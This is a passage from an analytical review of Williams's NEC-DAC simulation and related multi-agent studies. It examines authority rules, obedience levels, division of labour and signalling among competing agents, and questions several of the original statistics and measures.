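| Age v. merit | 16–13 | 531–469 | 0.088 | 0.22 |
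| Age v. age and merit | 32–29 | 509–491 | 0.571 | 0.70 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the rules had no effect. The p-values in *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* match a calculation that treats the two scores in each contest as separate results, although either score determines the other. The last column corrects for this using the correlations Williams reports. The first four results remain convincing, but the last two could easily be due to chance.

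Tribes with commands did better in competition, and age was a better basis for authority than letting everyone command. Williams ranks merit above no authority. He never had the two compete directly, but the indirect evidence supports him. Merit scored slightly higher than no authority when each faced tribes in which everyone commands (416 to 395), and much higher when each faced tribes using the age rule (469 to 362).

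The results were different when a tribe lived alone. Williams timed how long single tribes took to reach a score of 200, with 40 to 50 trials for each rule. Tribes took 294,000 seconds on average under the age rule, 320,000 under merit, 327,000 with no authority and 332,000 when everyone could command. The age rule was therefore about 10 per cent faster than the others. Letting everyone command brought no gain over having no authority, although it had won 18 of the 21 contests between the two. Williams had too little data for the combined rule, and he doesn't report how much the times varied within each rule.

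Competition could turn a small advantage in building speed into a lopsided record, but in this case there was no advantage. Williams attributes the difference to the greater complexity of a world with enemies and scarcer bricks. Trial length may also matter, because the solo trials ended after about one and a half lifetimes. If commands help mainly by training newcomers, their benefit had less time to build up. Solo trials of a million seconds would help to separate the two explanations.

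Another problem with the comparison is that a tribe without authority may lose to one with commands partly because its memory is worse. Without authority, no commands are obeyed, so the tribe's signal networks get no feedback to learn from. Each signal network also sets five memory registers that both of an animat's networks read. In the trained animat whose weights Williams examined, these registers mattered much more than the five set by the action network.

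A fairer control would be a tribe with an obedience multiplier of 1. Its commands would not change what listeners do, but listeners would still send feedback whenever they happened to choose the commanded act. Williams included such tribes in his obedience trials and reports that low multipliers did worse than moderate ones, which suggests that the commands themselves have some benefit.

### Should the young obey the old?

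Williams expected command by merit to work better than command by age, since it seemed odd for a successful young animat to take orders from a less successful elder. He suggests that obeying the elder might still help, because it may have behaved badly in its youth and learned better since, in which case its low score reflects old mistakes.

Another possible reason is that an animat's score depends on its action network, which controls building and fighting, while its commands come from a separate signal network. An animat can therefore be good at fetching bricks and bad at telling others what to do. An elder has had longer to learn from listeners' feedback, even if it has built little itself.

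Williams also considered a different explanation for the age rule's advantage, which was that it spares old animats from having to change their ways to obey youngsters. He added the combined rule to test this. The rules differ in which of four kinds of command they allow:

| Command | Everyone | Age | Merit | Age and merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an older, higher scorer to a younger, lower scorer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
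| From an older, lower scorer to a younger, higher scorer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| From a younger, higher scorer to an older, lower scorer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| From a younger, lower scorer to an older, higher scorer | Yes | No | No | No |

The combined rule did not do measurably better or worse than the age rule, even though it stops elders from commanding higher-scoring youngsters. Williams concludes that the age rule beats merit because successful youngsters obey their lower-scoring elders, but the explanation he rejected fits this result at least as well, since neither rule lets the young command the old.

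Other contests give Williams's conclusion some support. Everyone-commands beat merit, so commands from lower scorers to higher scorers seem to have helped on balance. Age beat everyone-commands, so commands from young to old seem to have hurt. These results suggest that low-scoring elders were useful commanders, which conflicts with the close result between age and the combined rule. Williams did not run a contest between merit and the combined rule, which would help because they differ only in whether successful youngsters can command less successful elders. Age's lead over merit is also too small to be sure of.

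### Commands as lessons

A newcomer's network gives each of the 12 acts about the same probability. To add a brick to the tower, the animat has to fetch the right brick, go to the tower and drop it. Its chance of choosing those three acts in a row is 1 in 1,728 (12 × 12 × 12). If elders command each act at the right moment and the obedience multiplier is 6, each act's probability rises from 8 to 35 per cent, and the chance of the whole sequence rises to about 1 in 23. The reward for placing the brick then makes the newcomer more likely to repeat the sequence without being told.

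Callers have some of the information they need to give such lessons. One input to the signal network shows what the nearest tribe mate is doing, if it is in sight, so a caller can learn to say "go to the tower" to an animat that has been fetching a brick.

Williams found that newcomers could get nearly the same benefit without being taught. In an early version of NEC-DAC, every new animat had a *random start phase*, in which it ignored its networks and chose acts and signals at random. It learned from the results, but its score did not change. Tribes whose elders could teach did hardly any better than tribes without teaching. Williams then limited the random start to the first generation. Later newcomers had to act on their own networks from the start, and without teaching they tended to settle into mediocre habits. For example, an early reward for winning a fight could make an animat favour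 fighting before it had discovered how to build. After this change, tribes with commands did clearly better.

The commands probably helped more by guiding newcomers' exploration than by coordinating the group. If their main use were coordination, such as sending one animat for brick 3 and another for brick 4, they should have kept helping animats that had learned to build through random practice, but they added little for those animats. Williams gives no scores for these comparisons, so we can't tell how much benefit from coordination remained.

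Williams prefers teaching to random starts because no real organism can explore without consequences. That is a fair point about animals, but it means the advantage of commands depends on how heavily the designer penalizes a newcomer's mistakes. Williams compares the age rule to an apprenticeship in which guidance decreases as the learner gains experience. He likens this to simulated annealing, a search method that makes large random changes at first and smaller ones later.

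In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil*, Cangelosi and Harnad (2000) measured how much agents can gain by learning from others. Their simulated foragers first learned to eat mushrooms with spotted tops, to mark the location of those with dark stalks, and to make a different call for each act. They then had to learn to return to mushrooms with both features. One group learned this by "sensorimotor toil", seeing each mushroom's two relevant features and three irrelevant ones. The other learned by "symbolic theft", hearing the calls for each mushroom without seeing its features.

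The best foragers returned correctly to an average of 54.7 mushrooms after theft and 44.1 after toil. When thieves and toilers started in equal numbers, the thieves took over the population in fewer than ten generations. Theft cannot completely replace toil, though, because some agents must first learn from experience what the calls stand for.

Commands differ from symbolic theft, though Williams regards them as a form of it, because an animat that obeys "fetch brick 3" still has to carry out the act and learn from its reward. The thieves' training also involved more than hearsay. The program corrected their mistakes about when to return, as it did for the toilers, but the calls gave the thieves something simpler to learn from.

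### Which elders to learn from

Williams also compares the age rule with an experiment on simulated robot arms. Marocco, Cangelosi and Nolfi (2003), in *The Role of Social and Cognitive Factors in the Emergence of Communication*, evolved arms that earned points for staying in contact with a sphere and avoiding a cube. The arms could not see, so without help they had to touch an object to learn its shape. After handling an object, each arm produced one of two signals, which an arm in the next generation received. In some runs each arm heard only its parent, while in others it could hear any member of the previous generation.

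The signals had no meaning at first. The researchers counted a code as successful if at least half the final generation used different signals for the two objects. When arms heard only their parents, a code succeeded in 5 of the 10 runs that allowed signals from the start, and in 7 of the 10 that introduced them after 50 generations of practice with the objects. When arms could hear the whole previous generation, no code succeeded in 20 runs. Partial codes often appeared and then died out, and the longest lasted 17 generations.

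Age cannot explain the difference in results between hearing only a parent and hearing everyone, because listeners in both versions heard only their elders. Williams nevertheless likens the first version to the age rule and the second to everyone-commands. Marocco and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is kinship, since a parent that signals well helps offspring that carry its genes. The other is consistency, since a parent always uses the same signal for the same object, while different speakers may use different ones. Hearing only a parent is also partly a merit rule, because only the best 20 of 80 arms reproduced. Every parent had therefore been successful, while three-quarters of the previous generation had not.

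Consistency is less of a problem in NEC-DAC because the signals have built-in meanings. "Fetch brick 3" has the same effect whichever elder gives the command. However, nine elders can still give a newcomer conflicting orders.

### How much should a listener obey?

Williams ran 80 contests in which each tribe had a random obedience multiplier from 0 to 9, or about 16 tribes for each value, and he also tried 32 and 64. With a multiplier of 0, a listener never does what it is told, so every command works as a ban. Williams judged values of about 6 to be best. Tribes with multipliers of 32 and 64 scored close to 500, the average for all contests.

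He concludes that a tribe whose members always obeyed would do worse than one whose members sometimes refused, but he did not simulate an always-obedient tribe. He inferred this partly from the nine contests in which animats that chose by chance beat animats that always took the act with the strongest output. The losing animats never chose by chance, whereas an animat that always obeyed would give up chance only when it received a valid command.

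He came nearest to absolute obedience with a multiplier of 64. At that value, a command would raise the probability of an act from, say, 1 in 12 to 85 per cent, compared with 35 per cent when the multiplier is 6. Tribes with a multiplier of 64 therefore obeyed most commands, and they still did about as well as the average tribe. Some freedom to refuse may still help, because a command can be out of date by the time the listener acts on it, for example if another animat has already placed brick 3. The experiment doesn't show that full obedience would be harmful, and with so few tribes for each value, the best multiplier could easily be somewhat above or below 6.

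NEC-DAC's animats cannot adjust their own obedience. Williams describes VUSCAPE, a 2005 simulation by Buzing, Eiben and Schut in which evolution adjusts the animats' obedience. These animats eat sugar, and one that finds a pile too big to finish can call for help. One gene sets how likely an animat is to call, and another sets how likely it is to respond. When the researchers reduced how much an animat could eat at once, so that it lost less by sharing, both probabilities rose over the generations.

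Williams suggests letting each animat learn a separate multiplier for each tribe mate, based on how reliable that tribe mate's commands have been. Authority would then depend on the quality of a caller's advice, for which age and score are only rough guides. The animats would first need a way to recognise each other, which they lack.

### Authority in newer agent teams

Authority can depend on the situation instead of a fixed ranking. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the leader can change from one state of the world to the next. NEC-DAC's rules for who commands whom don't depend on who knows most about the situation. Under the age rule, a young animat that has just seen the tower cannot command an elder that hasn't seen it for hours. Under the everyone-commands rule it can, but so can animats that know nothing useful.

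A ranking can also form without any rule. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* measures dependence between agents. The same measure could show whether some animats had become leaders in tribes where everyone could command. It would need a minimum threshold, because the published method counts any difference between two agents, however small, as a hierarchy.

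In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025), teams of language models that communicated as peers scored 5.26 points more on average than hierarchical teams. The advantage was clear on two tests of strategic and common-sense questions, but small and uncertain on tests of social reasoning and implicit hate speech. The paper suggests that messages may lose information as they pass between levels. This cannot happen in NEC-DAC, where commands go straight from caller to listener. A NEC-DAC newcomer also has much more to gain from an experienced commander, because it starts with random weights, while language models start with a great deal of knowledge.

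The best arrangement may also depend on a team's size. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) points out that each member of a flat team may have to communicate with many others, while a single manager must track every worker and every part of the job. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of members, and a team of 100 has 4,950. The paper therefore proposes intermediate units that turn the overall objective into smaller goals. Williams tried tribes of 5 and 20 animats and found no significant difference from tribes of 10, but all of them used the age rule, so these trials don't show whether larger tribes need a different rule.

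*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compares two teams of language models that differ in a single link. In the flat team, the manager may only comment on a worker's output, while in the hierarchical team the worker is obliged to follow the manager's directive. According to the paper, earlier research on organising agents did not have to ask whether an agent's response to authority is a variable. Williams varied that response in 2006 by setting a single number. A language model has no such setting, so researchers have to measure how much an obligation changes what the worker does.

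## Do commands produce a division of labour in building?

A NEC-DAC tower needs five bricks in a fixed order, so a tribe can divide the work. One animat could keep fetching brick 1 and another brick 2, while others watch for enemies. The members of a tribe start with the same abilities and differ only in the random weights of their networks. Many still settled into different habits, and Williams concluded that commands caused a significant part of this division of labour. To study it, he needed to measure how much the members of a tribe differ.

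### Measuring how much animats differ

His measure, the *differentiation factor*, compares the order in which animats do things. With *N* possible acts there are *N*² possible sequences of two acts, such as fetching brick 3 and then going to the tower. The program counts how often each animat performs each sequence and converts the counts to frequencies that add up to 1. It then calculates the standard deviation of each sequence's frequency across the tribe, and averages the results over all the sequences:

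σ(*n*) = √( Σ over animats of [*f*(*a*, *n*) − *m*(*n*)]² / *A* )

DF = Σ over sequences of σ(*n*) / *N*²

Here *f*(*a*, *n*) is the frequency of sequence *n* for animat *a*, *m*(*n*) is the tribe's average for that sequence, and *A* is the number of animats. The same calculation with signals instead of acts gives a second factor.

Take a tribe of two animats that can only fetch or drop. The first always fetches and the second always drops:

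| Sequence | First animat | Second animat | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, fetch | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fetch, drop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop, fetch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop, drop | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The differentiation factor is (0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.25.

A real tribe should score much lower, because its score is an average over 144 sequences. Ten animats with 12 acts would differ most if each repeated a single sequence that no other animat used, and the factor would then be only 10 × 0.3 / 144, or about 0.02. *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* gives a typical value of 38 for trained tribes, so the published numbers must be on some other scale, which the dissertation doesn't state.

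A different scale cannot explain all of the results, however. Animats that chose their acts at random would each perform every sequence about 0.7 per cent of the time, so the formula would give them a factor close to zero. Yet Williams reports 105 for random behaviour, nearly three times the figure for trained tribes. The reason may be that the C code passes the counts to a routine called RankSequences before calculating the deviations. Williams doesn't print this routine, but if it replaces frequencies with ranks, as its name suggests, it would turn tiny chance differences between animats into large ones.

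A high factor does not by itself show that animats have roles. Williams also paired each act with acts further back. As the gap grew from one decision to eight, the factor rose from 38 to 42, but its correlation with score fell from 0.58 to 0.22. Some of what the factor measures therefore seems to be noise.

### Five bricks and five specialists

Williams ran 227 contests to test whether more differentiated tribes are more successful. Across the 454 tribes, score correlated with differentiation of acts (0.70) and differentiation of signals (0.61). The first correlation means that differentiation of acts statistically accounts for about half of the variation in score.

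As an example of differentiation, he describes six members of tribe 43-2 whose lives overlapped. Five each specialised in a different brick, though two of them also spent time fighting. The sixth mostly explored and defended. While all six were alive, the tribe outscored its opponent 145 to 38. Its differentiation factor for acts was 39.75, and the opponent's was 28.43.

This efficient-looking arrangement could have come about by luck. If five animats each chose a brick at random, they would cover all five bricks about 4 per cent of the time. Williams had hundreds of tribes to choose from, so he could expect to find some like this even if nothing had coordinated the animats. He doesn't report how many tribes divided the bricks this way.

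### Did commands assign the jobs?

In principle, commands could create specialists. Williams gives the example of an animat that tells one tribe mate to fetch brick 1 and then tells another to fetch brick 2, so they don't both go after the same brick. If each tribe mate repeatedly received its order and was rewarded for obeying, it would learn to fetch its brick without being told.

Dividing labour by command is difficult because each command goes to whichever tribe mate is nearest. A caller can tell whether this is the same animat as in its last think cycle, and it knows which signal it sent then, so it could repeat an order to the same listener or change the order when a new listener comes nearer. But it cannot recognise an earlier listener that returns after another has taken its place, so it cannot reliably keep each animat on one job over a lifetime. It can also see what the nearest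 animat is doing and might learn to order more of the same, which would strengthen an existing habit instead of assigning a new one.

Animats can also find jobs without help. Suppose three animats in a tribe fetch brick 3 and only one fetches brick 5. Each completed tower gives 10 points for each brick, so the brick 3 fetchers average 3.3 points per tower and the brick 5 fetcher gets 10. A newcomer would average 2.5 points by joining the first group and 5 by joining the second. If nobody fetches brick 5, the tower stays at four bricks, and bringing the missing one becomes the only way to earn a reward for building. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to push newcomers towards whichever job the tribe is neglecting.

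Other simulations have produced specialists without commands. Williams describes a model of ant colonies by Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz (1999), in which each ant has a threshold for every task and starts a task when the need for it exceeds that threshold. Doing a task lowers the ant's threshold for it and raises its thresholds for the others. Ants that begin with identical thresholds become strongly specialised. If a specialist dies, the need for its task grows until another ant takes over.

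Williams acknowledges that he could not separate jobs that animats found for themselves from jobs that commands gave them, because he had no way to stop animats from finding jobs. But the program chose each tribe's signals at random, so some tribes had more of the five fetching commands than others. If these commands created brick specialists, tribes with more of them should have been more differentiated. The correlation was −0.05, and with 454 tribes even a modest benefit would have been visible. The total number of signals did correlate with differentiation of acts, at 0.17. This explains only about 3 per cent of the variation, but because the signals were assigned at random, it suggests that having more of them made tribes slightly more differentiated.

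Tribe 43-2 had only three fetching commands, so at least two of its five brick specialists must have taken up their jobs without a command to fetch those bricks.

Even when fetching commands were available, animats may not have used them much. Williams prints the signals his highest-scoring animat sent at the end of its life. Of the last 76 signals, 63 were commands to go to the tower or drop a brick, and only two were commands to fetch one. Another member of the same tribe could order a listener to fetch brick 5, so the tribe had at least two fetching commands. Every brick specialist has to go to the tower and drop its brick, so the two common commands could speed up all of them but could not direct them to particular bricks.

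A specialist's own memory may have helped keep it at its job. One animat in tribe 43-2 fetched brick 3 almost exclusively. Four of the five memory registers set by its signal network took unusual values just before it fetched brick 3, went to the tower or dropped a brick. Williams suggests that the signal network used these registers to control what the action network did next, which would mean that the animat was in effect giving itself commands.

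The best evidence that commands contribute to roles comes from comparing the authority rules. These are the average differentiation factors for acts:

| Rule | One tribe alone | Two tribes competing |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | 12.62 | 32.62 |
| Everyone commands | 12.28 | 39.25 |
| Age | 10.95 | 39.31 |
| Merit | 12.02 | 36.10 |

In competition, tribes with authority were on average 17 per cent more differentiated than tribes without it, with a range of 11 to 21 per cent. But when tribes lived alone, those without authority were the most differentiated. If commands created roles directly, they should have done so in both settings. Tribes without authority also lost most of their contests, and low-scoring tribes generally had low differentiation. Whatever made them lose, such as signal networks that never received feedback, could therefore also have lowered their differentiation in competition.

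### Does specialising help a tribe?

Williams argues that differentiation must lead to high scores because an animat's score depends entirely on its behaviour. This rules out high scores causing differentiation, but good learning could cause both. Animats that learn well develop firm habits and score higher, and because each starts with different random weights, their habits may also differ. A tribe of good learners could then have both a high score and a high differentiation factor, even if its members gained nothing from being different. One weakness of this explanation is that an untrained newcomer raises the published factor, so learning would have to lower the factor at first and raise it later.

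A variation on the building task helps to decide between these explanations. In 15 contests, Williams let animats stack the bricks in any order, so a tribe no longer needed someone to bring each particular brick. Differentiation of acts rose from its usual 38 to 52, but its correlation with score fell from 0.58 to −0.13. The new correlation is a rough estimate because there were only 15 contests, but its margin of error, from about −0.6 to 0.4, is still hard to reconcile with 0.58.

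If good learning caused both differentiation and high scores, the two should have stayed linked after the rules changed. They did not, which suggests that specialising helps when a task has separate jobs that all need doing. When any brick will do, an animat can differ usefully from its tribe mates only by doing something other than fetching and dropping, the acts that earn most. This interpretation calls for some caution because scores varied much less in these contests, with a standard deviation of 51 instead of 132, which left less variation for differentiation to explain.

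### Dividing the work in advance

In another 15 contests, Williams divided the work himself. The program made each new animat either a spotter or a fetcher, with equal probability. Spotters could see bricks but not pick them up. Fetchers could pick up bricks but not see them, so they depended on spotters to tell them where the bricks were.

The differentiation factor for acts doubled to 76. It varied less from tribe to tribe because the program had divided every tribe in the same way. The factor is still well below the 105 that Williams reports for random behaviour, which is another sign that it is a poor measure of roles. Spotters fought more than fetchers because spotters could earn a reward only by fighting. Differentiation of signals fell from 12 to 7 because the animats used almost only the brick-location signals.

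In the clearest division of labour in NEC-DAC, the animats relied on information and made little use of commands. Placing bricks brings a reward, so a fetcher already has a reason to fetch them. But it needs their location, which an order to fetch brick 3 would not supply.

In this trial, the number of location signals a tribe had correlated only weakly with its score (0.17, not statistically significant), which is hard to explain. If Williams disabled about half of the signals at random, as he did in his main experiments, only about one tribe in 32 would have had location signals for all five bricks, and the others should have been unable to complete a tower. Either fetchers had some other way of finding bricks, or most of these tribes earned their scores in other ways.

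### Needing help without having separate jobs

Agents can depend on each other without dividing the work. In *Emerging communication and cooperation in evolving agent societies*, Buzing, Eiben and Schut (2005) varied how much the agents of VUSCAPE needed help. An agent needed at least one other agent to eat a pile of sugar larger than a set limit, and they shared the sugar equally. An agent that found such a pile could send a "call for assistance", which reached agents in the same row or column of the grid.

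The inherited tendencies to call and to listen both started at an average of 0.5. Buzing and colleagues ran ten populations at each limit, both with and without communication:

| Most sugar an agent could eat alone | Survived without calls | Survived with calls | Final tendency to call | Final tendency to listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (help never needed) | Yes | Yes | Slightly below 0.5 | 0.65 |
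| 3 | No | Yes | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Above 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | No | Yes | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0 (help always needed) | No | No | – | – |

The agents came to call and listen more as their need for help increased. Listening increased even when they didn't need help, but calling became common only when they did, which surprised Buzing and colleagues. This is probably because a call always gives the listener useful information about food, while an agent that can easily find smaller piles loses little by staying silent.

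The calls did not create roles. Any agent could call or respond, and those that met at a pile all ate. Despite its name, the call works more like a report than a command. It gives the position and size of a pile, and an agent that hears it goes to the largest pile it knows of, which may be a different one.

The benefit also depended on when the program deleted messages. Populations did equally well whether it deleted a message once an agent had read it or once help had arrived. When it deleted messages after a fixed time, from 1 to 10 cycles, every population died out.

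### Commands between agents with different abilities

Signals are more likely to become commands when one agent knows what to do and another has to do it. Rawal, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2012) set up such a pair in a simulated hunt in *Evolution of a Communication Code in Cooperative Tasks*. One predator could see but not move, like Werner and Dyer's females, and the other could move but not see. They swapped roles halfway through each trial. At every step, the seeing predator sent the other a number, which had no meaning at first. The two shared the reward for each prey they caught.

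After 1,000 generations of neuroevolution, each predator sent only two different numbers when it was the one that could see. In one pair's code, these meant "go down" and "go left". Two directions were enough because the opposite edges of the grid joined, so a predator that kept going down and left could reach any square. On a grid 100 squares wide, reaching a square this way takes about 99 steps on average, compared with 50 for a predator that can also go up and right.

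Each of the two predators had learned to send one set of commands and obey another, so they did not share a code. To produce a common code, Rawal and colleagues had one seeing predator direct two blind ones over separate channels, and swapped the blind predators' networks once in every trial so that each network had to understand both channels. Agents that give orders and agents that take them may therefore need to change places, as well as need to communicate, to develop a shared code.

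The Architect-Builder Problem applies the same kind of division to construction, with an architect guiding a builder that receives no reward. Barde and colleagues fixed the roles from the start, as in the hunt, so the commands that emerged resulted from the division of labour and did not cause it.

The inspiration was an experiment with people by Vollmer and colleagues (2014). The architect and the builder sat in different rooms. The architect watched the builder's work on video and could respond only by pressing one of ten buttons. The builders worked out both what the buttons meant and what they were supposed to build.

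Barde and colleagues' artificial builders learned what the symbols meant only because the architect guided them. In a simplified version of the problem, the builder started with habits that made it hard to direct. Pairs always succeeded if the architect had chosen its symbols with the goal in mind during training, but only 3 per cent of the time if it had sent random symbols, because the builder had then strengthened its initial habits.

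The resulting commands also helped pairs with tasks they had not trained on. Without further training, pairs that had learned to put a block in a given place could also grasp blocks and build lines more than 85 per cent of the time, about as well as pairs trained on all the tasks. Pairs trained only on grasping did less well on the other tasks. Placing a block is a step in building a line, so a builder that can follow directions for placing can already do most of what building a line requires.

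More recent studies of building mostly begin with agents that already have a language. In the Minecraft task in *BAP v2* (2025), an architect instructs a builder in ordinary language, and only the architect can see the target structure. An instruction such as "place a floating yellow block" leaves much of the work to the builder, who has to put down a supporting block first and remove it afterwards. *CRAFT* (2026) uses language models for both roles. On each of 20 turns, one to three "directors" give advice, and then a builder makes a move. The directors can read their whole conversation, but the builder receives only the advice from the current turn.

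*Socialized Learning and Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gave language-model agents a task that encouraged them to take different roles, but how far and how consistently they specialised depended on what they learned. They also learned to replace some of their words with more efficient visual signals. The agents in *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) are more like those of Barde and colleagues because they learn their signals from reward alone, but they forage together instead of building.

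People who build together soon stop giving instructions for every block. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (2026) followed pairs who assembled block towers over twelve trials. On average, their references to single blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6, while references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. They also became more accurate. The artificial architect, by contrast, has to keep directing every step. Barde and colleagues suggest penalizing it for each message, to see whether the pair would develop commands that cover more of the work.

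## What happens to signalling when agents fight or compete?

In most of the experiments so far, a sender gains when its receiver understands. This changes when an enemy can overhear the signal, or when the receiver wants the same food as the sender. In NEC-DAC, two enemy tribes compete for bricks and can attack each other.

### Combat between tribes

An animat can attack any enemy within sight, and the program then compares their strengths. Each animat's strength starts with its *combat power*, a number from 0 to 1 that drops to 0 when the animat starts a fight and recovers by 0.1 each think cycle. An animat that isn't carrying a brick gets an extra 1. An animat under attack gets another 1 if it has chosen to defend and is near its own tower.

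| Situation | Strength at full combat power | Strength just after starting a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a brick | 1 | 0 |
| Not carrying a brick | 2 | 1 |
| Defending near its own tower, without a brick | 3 | 2 |

Both animats in a fight drop any bricks they have. The stronger one gains a point. The weaker one loses a point, moves away from the winner and waits an extra five seconds before making another decision. An attacker's strength is never more than 2, so an animat that defends its tower without carrying a brick can at worst tie.

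At first, Williams gave no points for winning fights. Winners still benefited indirectly, because the loser dropped its brick and could do nothing for 5, 20 or 50 seconds. But most animats did better by building, so they rarely fought. Williams wanted enough combat for some animats to specialise in it, so he rewarded winning directly. The amount of fighting in NEC-DAC therefore reflects his scoring rules and doesn't show that competing builders will generally come to fight.

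An animat can attack an enemy and order a tribe mate to attack at the same time. Williams argues that only one of the attackers would then face the enemy at full power, so the others would have a better chance. His published rules don't quite support this, because an animat's combat power falls only when it starts a fight, not when another animat attacks it. If the enemy is carrying a brick, the first attack makes it stronger by forcing it to drop the brick. A joint attack could help against an animat that is defending its tower, because the first attack ends the defence and the second attacker doesn't face the defence bonus.

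A better time to order an attack is just after an enemy has started a fight, because its combat power then takes ten think cycles, or about 21 seconds, to recover. The caller's signal network receives the combat power of the caller's target, so it could learn to give the order at that moment. But the order can't specify a target, so the listener attacks whichever enemy it has targeted itself, which may be a different one at full strength.

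Orders to attack or defend made no measurable difference to the results. When two tribes with the age rule competed, tribes that could order attacks scored 98 per cent of the average, and so did tribes that could order a defence. Neither figure differs significantly from 100 per cent. This may be partly because fights have little effect on the score. A win puts the tribes only two points further apart, while a single brick is worth ten.

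### When the enemy is listening

Signalling carries some risk even in the standard version of NEC-DAC. An enemy within earshot cannot understand a signal, but it can tell where the signal came from and approach the sender. An animat could reduce this risk by staying silent while its combat power is low, but Williams did not see any do so.

In 15 further contests, he let animats understand the enemy's signals for brick locations. If animats are scattered at random, about 2.0 enemies and 1.8 tribe mates hear each signal. The sender cannot see most of the area in which others can hear its signal.

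In the standard contests, tribes with more location signals available scored slightly higher (a correlation of 0.11). When enemies could understand the signals, the correlation was −0.17. It changed in the expected direction, but −0.17 isn't statistically significant. With only 30 tribes, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.5 to 0.2, a range that includes 0.11.

Williams reports that animats learned to avoid the location signals, though with difficulty. He cites a fall in the differentiation factor for signals from 12 to 6, which he attributes to animats having fewer signals to choose from. But the same factor fell to 7 among the spotters and fetchers, which used location signals almost exclusively, so a low factor can't show which signals animats avoided. He doesn't give a count of the signals they sent, which would settle the question.

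It is also unclear how the animats could have learned to avoid these signals. The feedback that trains signal networks concerns commands and doesn't cover what an enemy gained by overhearing a location. The sender may later lose a reward because an enemy took a brick, but nothing connects that loss with the signal.

Williams compares his result with one from *Conditions enabling the emergence of inter-agent signalling in an artificial world* (Reggia, Schulz and colleagues, 2001). According to *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation*, that study found that a modest number of eavesdropping predators reduced the proportion of agents that signalled only slightly, from 100 to 95 per cent. Williams takes both results to show that eavesdropping has a fairly slight effect. However, the 2001 study measured the proportion of agents that signalled, whereas Williams measured the correlation between available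 signals and score. In a technical report on their simulator, Reggia, Schulz and colleagues describe a world set up so that signalling could improve survival. Signalling may therefore have persisted because its benefits there were large, and it might not survive eavesdropping as well where it is less useful.

### Rivals in the same colony

A signaller's own group can also contain rivals. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) studied this with simulated robots that searched for food in an arena three metres square, which also contained poison. Both the food and the poison gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper around them. A robot gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison.

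Each robot could also turn on a blue light that others could see. The light used no energy, but attracting others to the food could make it harder for a robot to feed, because only eight of a colony's ten robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

A small network with ten inputs and three outputs controlled each robot. Two outputs drove its tracks and the third switched the light. The weights started out random, so the light had no meaning at first. The researchers evolved populations of 100 colonies for 500 generations under four sets of conditions, with 20 runs of each. In each set, the robots in a colony were either identical copies or unrelated, and the program bred the next generation either from the best fifth of all robots or from every robot in the best fifth of colonies. For comparison, the researchers also evolved colonies whose lights didn't work.

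| Robots in a colony | Program selected | Effect of working lights on foraging | Where robots signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Improved | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 |
| Identical | Best robots | Improved | Near food or near poison |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Improved | Near food or near poison |
| Unrelated | Best robots | Worsened | Away from food |

Suppose a robot signals at the food and loses 1 point to crowding, while each of its nine companions gains half a point. The colony gains 3.5 points overall, which helps it if the program selects colonies. If the program selects individual robots but the companions are identical copies, the genes for signalling still gain, because all nine companions carry them. But if the program selects individuals and the companions are unrelated, the signaller has lowered its own score and raised its competitors'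 scores.

In this last case, the robots evolved to signal away from the food. They were still attracted to blue light in 17 of the 20 runs, which seems odd if the light was misleading. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots at first flashed at random. Because many gathered at the food, more blue light came from there, and robots that approached the light found food sooner. Once the others were following the light, a robot could reduce crowding at the food by flashing somewhere else. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as this explanation predicts.

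If the misleading light is a report that there is food nearby, it is false, but if it is a command to come, it cannot be false and succeeds whenever another robot approaches. Millikan's account of the hen's food call helps here because it gives such a call two conditions for success. The receiver must come, and there must be food to make coming worthwhile. When the misleading light attracts another robot, it meets the first condition but not the second.

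Honest codes were not always the best available. Among identical robots selected by colony, those that signalled near food scored 260 on average and those that signalled near poison scored 197. None of these populations switched codes in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed only its signals or only its responses would have done worse. In the two other conditions where lights helped, robots that signalled near poison did so only about a fifth of the time they detected it, compared with 82 per cent among the identical robots selected by colony. Four of the populations that rarely signalled near poison switched to signalling near food, probably because abandoning their old code did them less harm.

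Montes-Gonzalez gave his e-pucks identical controllers and a shared score because of results like these. A conflict of interest therefore can't explain the runs in which his robots never evolved a useful signal.

### Why some information leaks out

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, returned to unrelated robots selected as individuals. They first made the robots flash at random half the time, so the light could only be a cue. By the third generation, robots were gathering near the food, which made blue light more common there than elsewhere. After generation 9, robots were consistently attracted to the light.

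The researchers then let evolution control when the robots flashed. To measure how much the light revealed, they divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by how much blue light they contained. They recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on, which gives four proportions, *p*₁ to *p*₄. The uncertainty about the food's direction is

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

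and the information in the light is

*I* = (*H*max − *H*) / *H*max

Here *H*max is the uncertainty when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. *I* is 0 if the light reveals nothing about the food and 1 if it always reveals the direction.

The average index rose to 0.12 by generation 16. The index would be 0.12 if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent. The average then fell sharply until about generation 46, as robots evolved to flash less near the food. But it never reached zero, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light for all 500 generations.

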